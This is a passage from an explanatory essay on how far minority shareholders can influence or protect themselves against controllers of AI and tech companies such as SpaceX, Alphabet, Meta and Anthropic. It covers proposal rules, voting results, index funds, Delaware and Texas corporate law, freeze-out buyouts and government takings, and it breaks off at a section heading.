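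The company can leave a proposal out on certain grounds, for example because it concerns ordinary business. For decades, companies first asked the SEC's staff whether they would object, and the answers worked as informal rulings. In November 2025, the staff announced that they would stop judging most of these requests for the season from October 2025 to September 2026. A company still had to give notice, but if it stated that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, the staff would reply that they had no objection. A proponent who disagreed could campaign against the directors or sue, which costs far more than writing a proposal.

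Texas lets companies set much higher barriers to shareholder proposals. A 2025 law allows a listed company to accept proposals only from holders of at least $1 million or 3% of its voting shares. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX, mentions only the 3% test. At the offering price of $135, 3% of SpaceX would cost about $53 billion.

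Even if $1 million of shares were enough, the proponent would have to hold them for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Elon Musk has about 82% of SpaceX's votes, so nobody could meet this requirement without soliciting him.

### How outside shareholders voted

At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports 3,847 million votes for, 8,503 million against and about 20 million abstentions, so support was 31.1%, counting abstentions in the total.

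Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so outside support for the proposal has to be estimated. Its Class B shares, which have ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders, carry 8,358 million votes. If their holders cast all of them against the proposal, then outside shareholders cast the other 4,012 million of the 12,370 million total votes, and 3,847 million of those (95.9%) were in favor.

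This is the highest estimate the totals allow, because it assumes that every Class B holder voted against. A more cautious method is to subtract only the votes of Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have 52.7% of the total, which leaves support among everyone else at about 79%.

The table uses the first method for Alphabet and removes only Zuckerberg's votes for Meta.

| Company and meeting | Proposal | Total support | Estimated outside support |
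|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | One vote per share | 31.1% | 96% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 12% |
| Meta, 2026 | End the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 33% |
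| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Report on data centres and climate commitments | 18.2% | No dominant founder |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 13.4% | No dominant founder |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% | No dominant founder |

Outside shareholders overwhelmingly want equal votes, as they did a year earlier, when the equal-voting proposal at Alphabet received 30.6% support. In PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the proposal's backers put that at 98% of unaffiliated Class A votes. Founder control clearly decided the votes on equal voting, but not those on AI, because most outside shareholders rejected every AI proposal in the table. Equal voting would have given these shareholders more power over AI, but there is little sign that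 they would have used it to demand more caution.

Support for AI proposals also seems to be falling. Microsoft reported 13.4% support for the proposal on data use, down from about 36% for a similar one in December 2024. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple, which has a single class of shares, backed a proposal for a report on its use of AI. A year later its shareholders rejected a proposal on how it acquires data for AI. But two human rights proposals at Microsoft won more than a quarter of the vote in December 2025, after protests over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology, GeekWire reported.

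An Amazon shareholder proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council received 49,093 votes for and 7.9 billion against. The result is almost no evidence of shareholders' opinions, because the proponents presented the proposal under Amazon's bylaws at the meeting itself, and people who had voted in advance probably had no chance to vote for it.

A founder's votes can also stop a proposal from coming back. Under the SEC's rule, a company may exclude a repeated proposal that won less than 5% in its last vote if shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years. The threshold rises to 15% after two votes and 25% after three. Alphabet's proposal on AI training data won about 12% in both 2025 and 2026, so the company could exclude it in 2027 despite its estimated 38% support among outsiders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that it will qualify again, but appears to apply the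 15% threshold one vote too late. At SpaceX, a proposal that every shareholder except Musk supported would win only about 18%, so the company could exclude it after a third vote.

### Private engagement

Large investors often prefer to talk to companies in private. They meet directors and executives, explain how they plan to vote, and sometimes persuade a company to make a change before anyone proposes it. The main expense is staff time, and outsiders can seldom tell what the talks achieved.

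Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to vote against putting AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. Pressure from investors may have contributed to the committee's creation, but Alphabet could have had its own reasons.

The SEC has made it riskier for the biggest investors to pressure companies privately. In February 2025, its staff said that an investor who holds more than 5% of a company's shares and makes its support for directors conditional on a change may lose the right to use a short disclosure form for passive investors. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say.

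### The letters to SpaceX

Public letters are as cheap as private meetings and let investors join forces. On 13 May 2026, before SpaceX had published its prospectus, the heads of three public pension systems with more than $1 trillion in assets wrote to the company. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, asked it to:

- give every share one vote, or end the supervoting shares within seven years;
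- let others remove the chief executive or chair without that person's consent;
- have a majority of independent directors, independent committees, and a chair who is not also chief executive;
- drop mandatory arbitration of shareholders' claims;
- drop the rule that only holders of 3% may sue on the company's behalf;
- require independent directors and a majority of unaffiliated shareholders to approve large deals with Musk's other companies.

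Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, said the letter received no answer (Raimonde, Schwartzkopff and Marsh, 2026, *NYC Pensions Boss Says SpaceX's Disregard for Shareholders Has 'No Precedent'*). On 9 June, three days before trading began, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5.2 trillion, made many of the same requests. The co-signers included the New York State comptroller, the California teachers' pension fund and Levine. The Council also objected to SpaceX's plan to let insiders sell in stages, starting soon after its second-quarter results, whereas most companies make insiders wait 180 days.

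In July, *Public Company, Private Control* (Epstein, 2026) described how SpaceX had kept its supervoting shares, its limits on removing Musk and its restrictions on proposals. The company also formally adopted the arbitration bylaw, according to the National Law Review. The pension funds had asked for a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX considers most of its directors independent, but there is no evidence that the letters influenced the board's membership.

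SpaceX did not need to negotiate because investors wanted more shares than it was selling. It raised about $85.7 billion. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension refused to buy, and the British manager EdenTree expected to stay away, but together they manage only about $29 billion. After the listing, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing had left out the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

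### Why index funds keep holding

SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda responded to SpaceX's critics by suggesting that people who disliked its governance should not buy the shares. Index funds can't easily follow that advice, because they promise to match a published list of shares, normally in proportion to their market value. If a fund leaves out one of the largest companies, its returns will drift away from those of the index its customers chose.

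Levine, who oversees about $300 billion, said New York City's funds had never divested from a single company. The Norwegian manager Storebrand planned to keep SpaceX out of its active funds, but said its index funds might still hold it. AkademikerPension, however, decided to keep SpaceX out of its index investments too. Nell Minow, a governance adviser, wants large institutions to ask for new indexes without the company. But a fund that excludes SpaceX has to accept returns that differ from the market's.

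Index providers made SpaceX harder for investors to avoid. Nasdaq, FTSE Russell and CRSP changed their rules to admit very large new companies sooner, also with the expected Anthropic and OpenAI listings in mind, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX Misses the Spot for Governance-Focused Investors*. Supporters of fast entry argue that an index should reflect the market as it is, however well or badly companies are governed. S&P Dow Jones kept its requirements for trading history, tradable shares and profits, so SpaceX can't join the S&P 500 until at least June 2027.

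Nasdaq also triples the weight of companies with few tradable shares. SpaceX sold about 635 million shares, or 4.9% of the company. If those were the only tradable shares, SpaceX would be weighted as if 14.6% of its shares were tradable. Index funds that held 5% of the tradable shares of an ordinary company would then need 15% of SpaceX's. That extra demand supports the share price, which governance critics might hope to see fall. Morningstar calculates that if half the shares of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic became tradable, the three companies' weight in the whole US market index could rise more than tenfold, so index funds would have to buy shares as insiders sold them.

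Investors who can't sell have more reason to vote, and the largest asset managers have many votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found in "The Specter of the Giant Three" (2019) that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. This is enough to decide many close contests, such as the one at ExxonMobil. Dual-class shares greatly reduce that power. At Alphabet, BlackRock holds about 6% of Class A shares but has only 2.5% of the votes.

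### When selling works

Every sale needs a buyer, so selling puts pressure on a company only if it lowers the share price. In "The Impact of Impact Investing" (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investors' sales raise companies' cost of capital too little to change the companies' investment decisions, because other investors buy the shares at a slightly lower price. In "Exit versus Voice" (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that voting changes companies more effectively than selling does if most shareholders care even slightly about the harm a company does. But minority shareholders at SpaceX or Meta don't have enough votes to decide the outcome.

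A large fall in the share price hurts a company that has to issue new shares. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion needs to raise $80 billion. The buyers of the new shares will get 80 / 1,080, or 7.4% of the enlarged company. If heavy selling has halved the company's value, they will get 80 / 580, or 13.8%, leaving the existing owners, including the controller, with a smaller share. An American company can usually issue shares that its charter already authorises without asking shareholders, so shareholders who want to block the issue usually have to do so by refusing to buy.

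Paying staff in stock also makes a company vulnerable to a fall in its share price. Alphabet's stock pay cost $24.95 billion in 2025, and at half the share price it would have needed twice as many shares to provide the same pay. A company with too little cash to make up the difference might lose engineers.

Even after Anthropic's listing, its commitments were more than three times its cash, by Mowshowitz's and Zinner's figures, so most of the money to meet them must come from revenue, loans or new shares. If investors thought the controllers would never let them share in the profits, they could refuse to provide more money, much as Dutch shareholders did in 1622. But small shareholders would struggle to organise such a refusal, and a few large investors could undermine it by providing the money themselves.

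Alphabet was much less exposed in 2025. It generated $164.7 billion from its operations and spent $91.4 billion on data centres and other long-term assets. It could have paid its staff entirely in cash and still had about $48 billion left. It spent $45.7 billion buying back its own shares. For a company in that position, a lower share price makes buybacks cheaper, and selling mostly changes who the passive shareholders are.

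Companies can become dependent on outside money again. Axios reported that by June 2026 Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI, and MarketBeat noted that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, had fallen sharply as it built data centres. But companies can borrow instead of turning to shareholders, and lenders care more about repayment than about shareholders' votes. In June 2026, Amazon sold notes that mature between 2029 and 2056.

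A company that governments and businesses could not do without might charge enough to fund itself indefinitely. Shareholders would then lose the power to withhold money when the company's decisions mattered most. Even before then, a founder with enough willing investors can take away their right to sell. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in 2026, most investors had to put their money into a partnership run by its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and agree not to sell for five years, according to reports that Epstein quotes. Liang made the largest investment himself.

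## What courts protect: duties, lawsuits and forced buyouts

A shareholder who can't outvote a controller can still go to court. Directors, officers and controlling shareholders owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Courts enforce loyalty much more strictly than care, so they rarely question a decision just because it turned out badly, but they look closely at one that enriched the person who made it. Shareholders therefore have some protection if a controller takes their money, but very little if the controller runs the company recklessly.

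Most of this law comes from Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet are incorporated. Tesla and SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024, and it is now much harder for their shareholders to sue.

### How closely a court looks

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts normally presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision was good for the company. A shareholder who can't disprove at least one of these loses. If Alphabet's directors spent $90 billion on data centres that proved unnecessary, they would almost certainly win, provided they had studied the forecasts and had no personal stake in the project. Even grossly careless directors usually pay nothing, because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse them from damages for carelessness.

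The presumption disappears when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, or gets something from it that the other shareholders don't. The court then applies entire fairness review, its strictest standard. The controller has to prove that the deal was fair, as the law firm Benesch explains. Judges ask whether the price was fair and how the deal came about, including who negotiated for the other shareholders and what those negotiators knew.

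A controller can avoid this review by giving up influence over the deal. The law firm Young Conaway (2025) traces this option to *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), a case about a controller's buyout. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed to apply the business judgment rule if the controller accepted from the start that the deal needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the minority shareholders' votes. In 2024 the court confirmed that other deals with a controller also needed both approvals to qualify for that rule. Delaware's legislature relaxed the requirement in 2025.

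### Releasing a dangerous model

Directors also have a duty to oversee legal risk, which lawyers call the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after employees broke the law on payments to doctors. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company cases, said directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting legal violations to them. They are liable if they make no such effort, or if they learn of a violation and knowingly do nothing.

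These claims are hard to win, but a few have succeeded. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The company's board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, insurers for Boeing's directors paid the company $237.5 million to settle a similar suit.

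An AI lab whose board never discussed the safety of its models would closely resemble Blue Bell. But *Caremark* covers violations of the law and generally doesn't cover business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to oversee the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, because making risky investments is legal. By the same reasoning, directors who heard that a model had a 5% chance of helping someone start an epidemic could probably still release it if no law forbade the release and they honestly thought it was right for the company. A public benefit corporation's balancing duty would rarely stop them either.

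Directors may not knowingly approve an illegal release, even if it would be profitable. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A board that knew its company was ignoring those rules would breach its duty of loyalty. Shareholders can use *Caremark* to enforce existing safety laws, but not to create new ones.

Any damages go to the company. The Boeing settlement paid nothing to the victims' families, and a lab that profited from a dangerous release might have no loss to recover. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued on a broader theory. He argued that because most shareholders own many companies, Meta harms its own investors when it profits by damaging the rest of the economy. The Court of Chancery dismissed his suit in 2024, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that one company,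 regardless of what else the shareholders own.

### Suing on the company's behalf

Most of these claims belong to the company, so a shareholder has to bring them through a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or controller. The shareholder must have owned shares at the time of the wrong and keep them until the case ends. They must also ask the board to sue, or show that at least half the directors couldn't judge the request impartially.

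A controller who loses a derivative suit recovers part of the payment through his own shares, because the money goes to the company. If a court ordered Elon Musk to repay SpaceX $1 billion, his stake of about 46% would gain about $460 million in value, and the other shareholders' stakes would gain about $540 million.

Complaints that a company overpaid in shares or diluted its shareholders' votes are also derivative, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). A shareholder who loses their shares in a merger normally also loses the right to bring a derivative suit. A controller who had taken too much from a company could therefore escape most claims about it by buying out the minority shareholders.

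Derivative suits can recover substantial sums. Tesla shareholders accused the company's outside directors of granting themselves excessive stock options between 2017 and 2020. The directors settled by returning cash, stock and options and giving up some future pay, according to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*.

### Musk on both sides

The easiest way for a controller to take value from one company is to have it trade on bad terms with another in which he owns a larger share. Besides his SpaceX stake, Musk owns about 22% of Tesla, according to *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026). If Tesla overpaid SpaceX by $10 billion, Musk would gain $4.6 billion through SpaceX and lose $2.2 billion through Tesla. Tesla's other shareholders would lose $7.8 billion.

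In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel installer short of cash, for about $2.1 billion in Tesla shares. Musk chaired both companies and his cousins ran SolarCity. Shareholders sued, and in 2018 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case, although Musk had only about 22% of Tesla's votes. PLI (2019), a legal training publisher, notes that the judge considered Musk's "singularly important role" at Tesla and his history of removing managers. The other directors settled for $60 million, and Musk went to trial.

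Musk won the lawsuit over Tesla's purchase of SolarCity because the court found that Tesla had paid a fair price, even though he had been too involved in the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023. Musk also owned about 22% of SolarCity, so an inflated price would have gained him about as much there as it cost him at Tesla, though he had other reasons to rescue the company.

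Musk's later deals had no market price to check them against. In March 2025, xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in a share swap that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI with shares, valuing SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The former owners of xAI received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI had been worth only $150 billion, that fifth would have been worth $230 billion, and SpaceX's existing owners would have lost $80 billion. The loss would have fallen mostly on investors who owned SpaceX but not xAI. People who bought SpaceX shares in the June offering generally can't bring a derivative suit over the price, because they didn't own the shares at the time of the deal.

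SpaceX replaced Musk's unearned xAI award with 300 million of its own restricted shares, according to *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*. At the offering price of $135, they would be worth about $40 billion if he earned them all.

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on an advisory proposal for the company to invest in xAI. More votes were for than against, but the proposal failed because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against. Tesla's board agreed to invest about $2 billion anyway in January 2026, a few weeks before SpaceX bought xAI. Tesla's shareholders probably made money, since SpaceX later listed at a much higher value than it had in the xAI deal. That makes damages hard to show, even if the decision was unfair.

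Some Tesla shareholders sued Musk in 2024, arguing that he should have developed xAI's business inside Tesla. SpaceX's shareholders would have trouble making the same argument, because the company's charter lets Musk keep certain business opportunities for himself.

The most recent proposed deal, a merger of Tesla and SpaceX, failed. In October 2026, days after Musk called the merger a "good idea", both companies confirmed that committees of their directors were studying it, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026) reported that the committees couldn't agree on valuation and key terms, and that the companies ended the talks. This failure is good evidence that directors can resist a deal Musk wants. But the merger also needed the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding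 shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026), and Musk didn't have those votes.

### A forced buyout at a premium

In a freeze-out merger, a controller forces the minority to give up its shares for cash or other securities. Suppose an AI company trades at $1 trillion and its controller owns 80%. Insiders know of a breakthrough that gives the company a 10% chance of being worth $50 trillion. Otherwise it will be worth $0.5 trillion. Its expected value is

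0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.5 = $5.45 trillion

The minority's 20% is therefore worth $1.09 trillion. The controller offers a 30% premium over the market price, which looks generous but comes to only 0.2 × $1 trillion × 1.3 = $0.26 trillion. The minority loses $0.83 trillion in expected value, about three-quarters of what it owned.

The offer will probably look generous in hindsight too. Nine times out of ten, the breakthrough comes to nothing and the minority's stake would have been worth only $0.1 trillion, so the controller seems to have overpaid. The tenth time, the stake would have been worth $10 trillion. A market price of $1 trillion implies that outsiders put the chance of success at about 1%. The offer would be fair if the chance were about 1.6%.

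Disclosure would solve much of the problem if the controller obeyed the rules. Under the SEC's Rule 13e-3, which Wachtell Lipton's *2024 Going Private Guide* (2025) covers, a controller taking a company private must state whether it believes the deal is fair to the other shareholders, and why. Delaware requires a controller to disclose any fact that would matter to a reasonable shareholder. Federal courts judge the importance of an uncertain event by multiplying its probability by its size, and a 10% chance of a fiftyfold gain is plainly important. If the controller disclosed that chance and investors believed it, the share price would rise far above the offer.

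But the 10% may exist only as a belief shared by a few researchers and executives. They could avoid writing it down, describe the breakthrough as one promising result among many, or say disclosing details would help competitors. Outsiders have heard many AI companies predict enormous success, so they might not believe even an honest estimate.

Shareholders who reject the price can ask a Delaware court for an appraisal of their shares. They must not have voted for the merger, and the petition is due within 120 days of it, according to *Appraisal Rights Under Delaware Law*. Under the statute, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Delaware Appraisal Statute*, the court determines the fair value of the shares, excluding any value "arising from the accomplishment or expectation of the merger". That exclusion shouldn't matter here, because the breakthrough belonged to the company before the merger.

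The outcome depends on how much of the 10% chance the court accepts.

| What the court accepts | Value of the company | Value of the 20% stake |
|---|---|---|
| The market price | $1 trillion | $0.20 trillion |
| The deal price | $1.3 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| A 5% chance of success | $2.98 trillion | $0.60 trillion |
| The full 10% chance | $5.45 trillion | $1.09 trillion |

Delaware courts count future gains that can be proved as of the merger date, but not speculative ones. They also now rely heavily on market evidence. Michael Dell led a buyout of his computer company in 2013 at $13.75 a share, and the Court of Chancery later put the fair value at $17.62. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this in 2017, partly because the lower court had given no weight to the share price or the deal price. The market price is much worse evidence when the buyer has hidden something important, but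 shareholders have to prove the concealment. A court with internal forecasts might credit some of the 10%, but one with only rival experts' testimony could well award less than the deal price.

Appraisal also helps only the shareholders who petition for it. If holders of a quarter of the minority's shares petitioned and the court accepted the full 10%, they would receive $0.27 trillion instead of $0.065 trillion, and holders of the other three-quarters would receive nothing extra. The company would owe the petitioners interest at five percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate, though it can stop the interest by paying early, as described in Faegre Drinker's *Responding to Appraisal Demands*.

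A class action over the fairness of the deal can cover all the minority shareholders. If the controller hid the breakthrough, that would help their case, because the controller could not rely on a vote by people who didn't know about it. Courts can also award rescissory damages, the cash equivalent of undoing a deal. If the company was worth $50 trillion by the time of the trial, these could be as high as $9.74 trillion, the minority's $10 trillion stake minus what it had received. But the Delaware Supreme Court notes that the Court of Chancery has been "extremely reluctant to award such damages".

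The law would protect minority shareholders much better if the controller had left clear records of the breakthrough than if it had carefully avoided doing so. Some controllers may not need a freeze-out. If the controller in the example bought $100 billion of new shares at the market price, those shares would be 1/11 of a company with an expected value of $5.55 trillion, so they would be worth about $505 billion. The minority would keep its shares, but their expected value would fall by about $81 billion. A court would review the fairness of such a deal only if someone sued.

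### Musk's pay and Delaware's response

In 2018 Tesla's board offered Musk options over about 12% of the company's shares if Tesla met targets that included a market value of $650 billion. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved the plan with 73% of the vote. A shareholder with nine shares sued, according to Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court's Tesla decision* (2025). After a trial, the Court of Chancery found in January 2024 that Musk had effectively controlled the negotiation although he held only 21.9% of the votes, that the board had barely bargained with him, and that it had misled shareholders about its independence. The court cancelled the whole plan, even though Musk had met every target by then and the options were worth tens of billions of dollars.

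Tesla's shareholders approved the plan again in June 2024 and voted to move the company to Texas. The Court of Chancery refused to change its decision because of the new vote. On 19 December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan and awarded $1 in damages. It held that cancelling the options was the wrong remedy because nobody could give Musk back six years of work. The plaintiff had dropped his requests for other remedies, so the court had nothing else to award. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, and did not decide the question.

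The ruling shows that a court may be unable to undo a deal once the controller has carried out their side of it, though the court did not find that the pay was fair. An AI company's founder could make a lot of progress during a seven-year lawsuit.

Delaware passed SB 21 in March 2025, before that ruling, after Tesla's departure and threats from other companies alarmed the state. Most deals with a controller now avoid fairness review if either an independent committee or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves them. Freeze-outs of listed companies still need both approvals to avoid it. Mayer Brown's *Summary Table* (2025) shows that the stricter rule also covers deals that buy or cancel substantially all the minority's shares. A controller without the necessary approvals can still win by proving that the deal was fair.

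SB 21 also defines a controller as a person with a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with a majority holder's practical power. Musk's 21.9% of Tesla would not have been enough. Mark Zuckerberg clearly qualifies at Meta. On the statute's wording, the founders' company and the trust at Anthropic and the Foundation at OpenAI should also qualify.

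The law also restricts what shareholders can see before they sue. A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing can demand company records, but SB 21 limits most of these demands to formal documents such as minutes and materials from board meetings. In the freeze-out example, the evidence of a breakthrough would more likely be in researchers' messages.

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 after Clearway bought assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. The law applied even to past deals unless a suit was already under way by 17 February 2025, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. Rutledge argued that this took away a claim he already owned. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The court said his interest looked more like "an anticipated continuance of the existing law" than a property right (quoted in Jenkins,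 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*), so on this view shareholders don't own the legal standard that a court uses to protect them.

### Texas and arbitration

Texas went further with SB 29, passed in May 2025, which lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for derivative suits. SpaceX uses the maximum, so at a valuation of $1.75 trillion a plaintiff would need $52.5 billion of stock. The plaintiff in the case about Musk's pay owned nine shares. Unless earlier investors joined, the owners of more than three-fifths of the shares sold in the offering would have to sue together. Even then, Texas law protects directors and officers unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. It would therefore protect them if they released a dangerous model carelessly but legally.

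The 3% rule doesn't cover claims that belong to shareholders personally, such as a claim that they paid too much for their shares because the company lied about its business. Investors usually bring those claims as class actions. If a false statement costs a million shareholders $500 each, hardly any of them would sue alone, but together they have lost $500 million and can easily find a lawyer.

In September 2025 the SEC removed the main obstacle to banning these class actions by announcing that it would no longer delay a company's public offering over a clause forcing shareholders into arbitration. The SEC reasoned that federal law generally favours arbitration, and left courts to decide whether a particular clause is valid, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Delaware then barred its companies from requiring arbitration for claims about their internal affairs, so Anthropic can't require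 it for its shareholders' fiduciary claims.

SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy. The law professor Mohsen Manesh explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that the company's bylaws send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court can't hear it. Only federal courts can hear the most important kind of securities fraud claim, so those claims go to arbitration. The bylaws copy much of the procedure of a federal trial but forbid class actions in any forum. If more than three similar claims arrive within three years, all but the first have to wait, and its result doesn't bind the others.

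The class-action ban could also weaken the remedies for a freeze-out. SpaceX's minority shareholders would not need a 3% stake to contest the price of their own shares, but each would have to do so individually. Courts have not yet decided whether the ban is valid. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect the ban to be challenged, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Large investors could afford arbitration, but most people who bought a few shares through an app could not.

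### The argument over abusive lawsuits

Reformers argue that shareholder lawsuits mainly benefit lawyers. The plaintiff who challenged Musk's pay at Tesla held nine shares, worth about $3,150 when the board approved the pay, and the Court of Chancery awarded the plaintiff's lawyers $345 million. In the early 2010s, shareholders sued over more than 90% of large American mergers. Most of these suits ended with a few extra disclosures and a fee for the lawyers, and the other shareholders paid for the suits through the company. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) calls SB 21 a set of "common-sense protections" that also clarifies the rules and limits vexatious demands for records. Directors who know which approvals they need can make a good deal without years of litigation.

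Critics reply that the size of the plaintiff's holding is irrelevant, because any money recovered goes to the company. Large funds rarely sue, because they would pay the costs but share the benefits with every other shareholder, and because they want to stay on good terms with managers. If small shareholders can't sue either, a controller has less reason to treat the minority fairly. Faruqi & Faruqi's *Dexit Averted* says that SB 21 moves power from shareholders to boards and controllers. The firm earns fees from representing shareholders in these cases, but the firms that praise the law have corporate clients.

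The critics are right that courts can deal with abuse without blocking good suits. In 2016 the Court of Chancery began to reject merger settlements that gave shareholders nothing useful. In the pay case, the Delaware Supreme Court replaced the $345 million award with a fee based on the value of the lawyers' work. A 3% threshold, by contrast, blocks strong claims as well as weak ones. SB 21 is more defensible because someone other than the controller still has to approve a deal, but it relies heavily on directors being independent when the controller may have chosen them.

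Delaware officials also wanted to protect the revenue the state earns from companies incorporated there, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state. That revenue gives Delaware a reason to please whoever decides where a company is incorporated, which at a controlled company is the controller. In February 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, where shareholders have weaker rights to sue. The court did not require TripAdvisor's controller to prove that the move was fair, because he was not trying to escape any existing or threatened lawsuit.

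## The government as protector and rival claimant

Shareholders need a government strong enough to make a controller obey a court, but a government that strong can also take their shares or destroy most of their value. In 1995 the political scientist Barry Weingast called this the basic political dilemma of any economy. In the United States, shareholders' main protection is the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation".

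### What counts as a taking

A government that takes property outright must pay for it, normally at the market price. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a federal price-support programme that had required raisin growers to hand over 47% of one year's crop. The Court called this a taking, even though the growers kept a claim to any profit from the government's sales.

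Owners do much worse when the government leaves the property with them but restricts its use. The railway company Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal in New York and wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of it, which would have brought the company at least $3 million a year in rent. The city had made the station a landmark and refused permission. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the city owed nothing, because the company could still run the station at a reasonable profit and could use some of its building rights on nearby sites.

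Since then, judges have weighed how much a rule costs the owner, how much it upsets the expectations the owner had when investing, and whether the government's action resembles a seizure or an ordinary adjustment of rights for the public good. Owners seldom win under this test. If one of the pending bills to regulate frontier AI became law and an official blocked a dangerous model, the developer would probably lose too, because it would still have its other models and anyone who invests in an AI company in 2026 knows that regulation may come.

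If the government seized a lab's model weights, it would be taking the corporation's property, so the corporation, rather than its shareholders, would normally have to sue.

### AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In September 2008 the insurer AIG was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it up to $85 billion, and in return the government took 79.9% of the equity. A shareholder who had owned 1% of AIG was left with about 0.2%. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars.

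In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims decided in *Starr International v. United States* that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand AIG shares in return for its loan. The court still awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. Two years later, an appeals court threw out the finding of illegality. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had already decided not to sue.

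Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from banks, also needed rescuing in 2008. A federal agency took control of both, and the Treasury supplied money in return for preferred stock that paid 10% a year. In 2012, just as the companies were becoming profitable again, the agency and the Treasury replaced that dividend with nearly all the companies' profits. Over the next few years, the companies paid the Treasury over $100 billion more than they would have under the old dividend. Private shareholders kept their shares but lost any prospect of income from them.

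The shareholders lost again in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). The Supreme Court held that Congress had allowed the agency to put the public's interests ahead of those of the companies and their shareholders, so judges could not undo the 2012 deal. The Court agreed with the shareholders that the law gave the agency's director too much protection from dismissal by the president, but lower courts later awarded them no money for it. A separate suit for compensation under the Fifth Amendment failed in 2022. Only a contract claim succeeded. In 2023 a jury in Washington awarded one group of shareholders $612 million because the deal had violated their reasonable expectations under the terms of their shares.

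These cases are discouraging for shareholders, but both involved companies that would probably have collapsed without public money. A government that took 80% of a healthy AI company could not argue that the shares would otherwise have been worthless.

### Pressure without ownership

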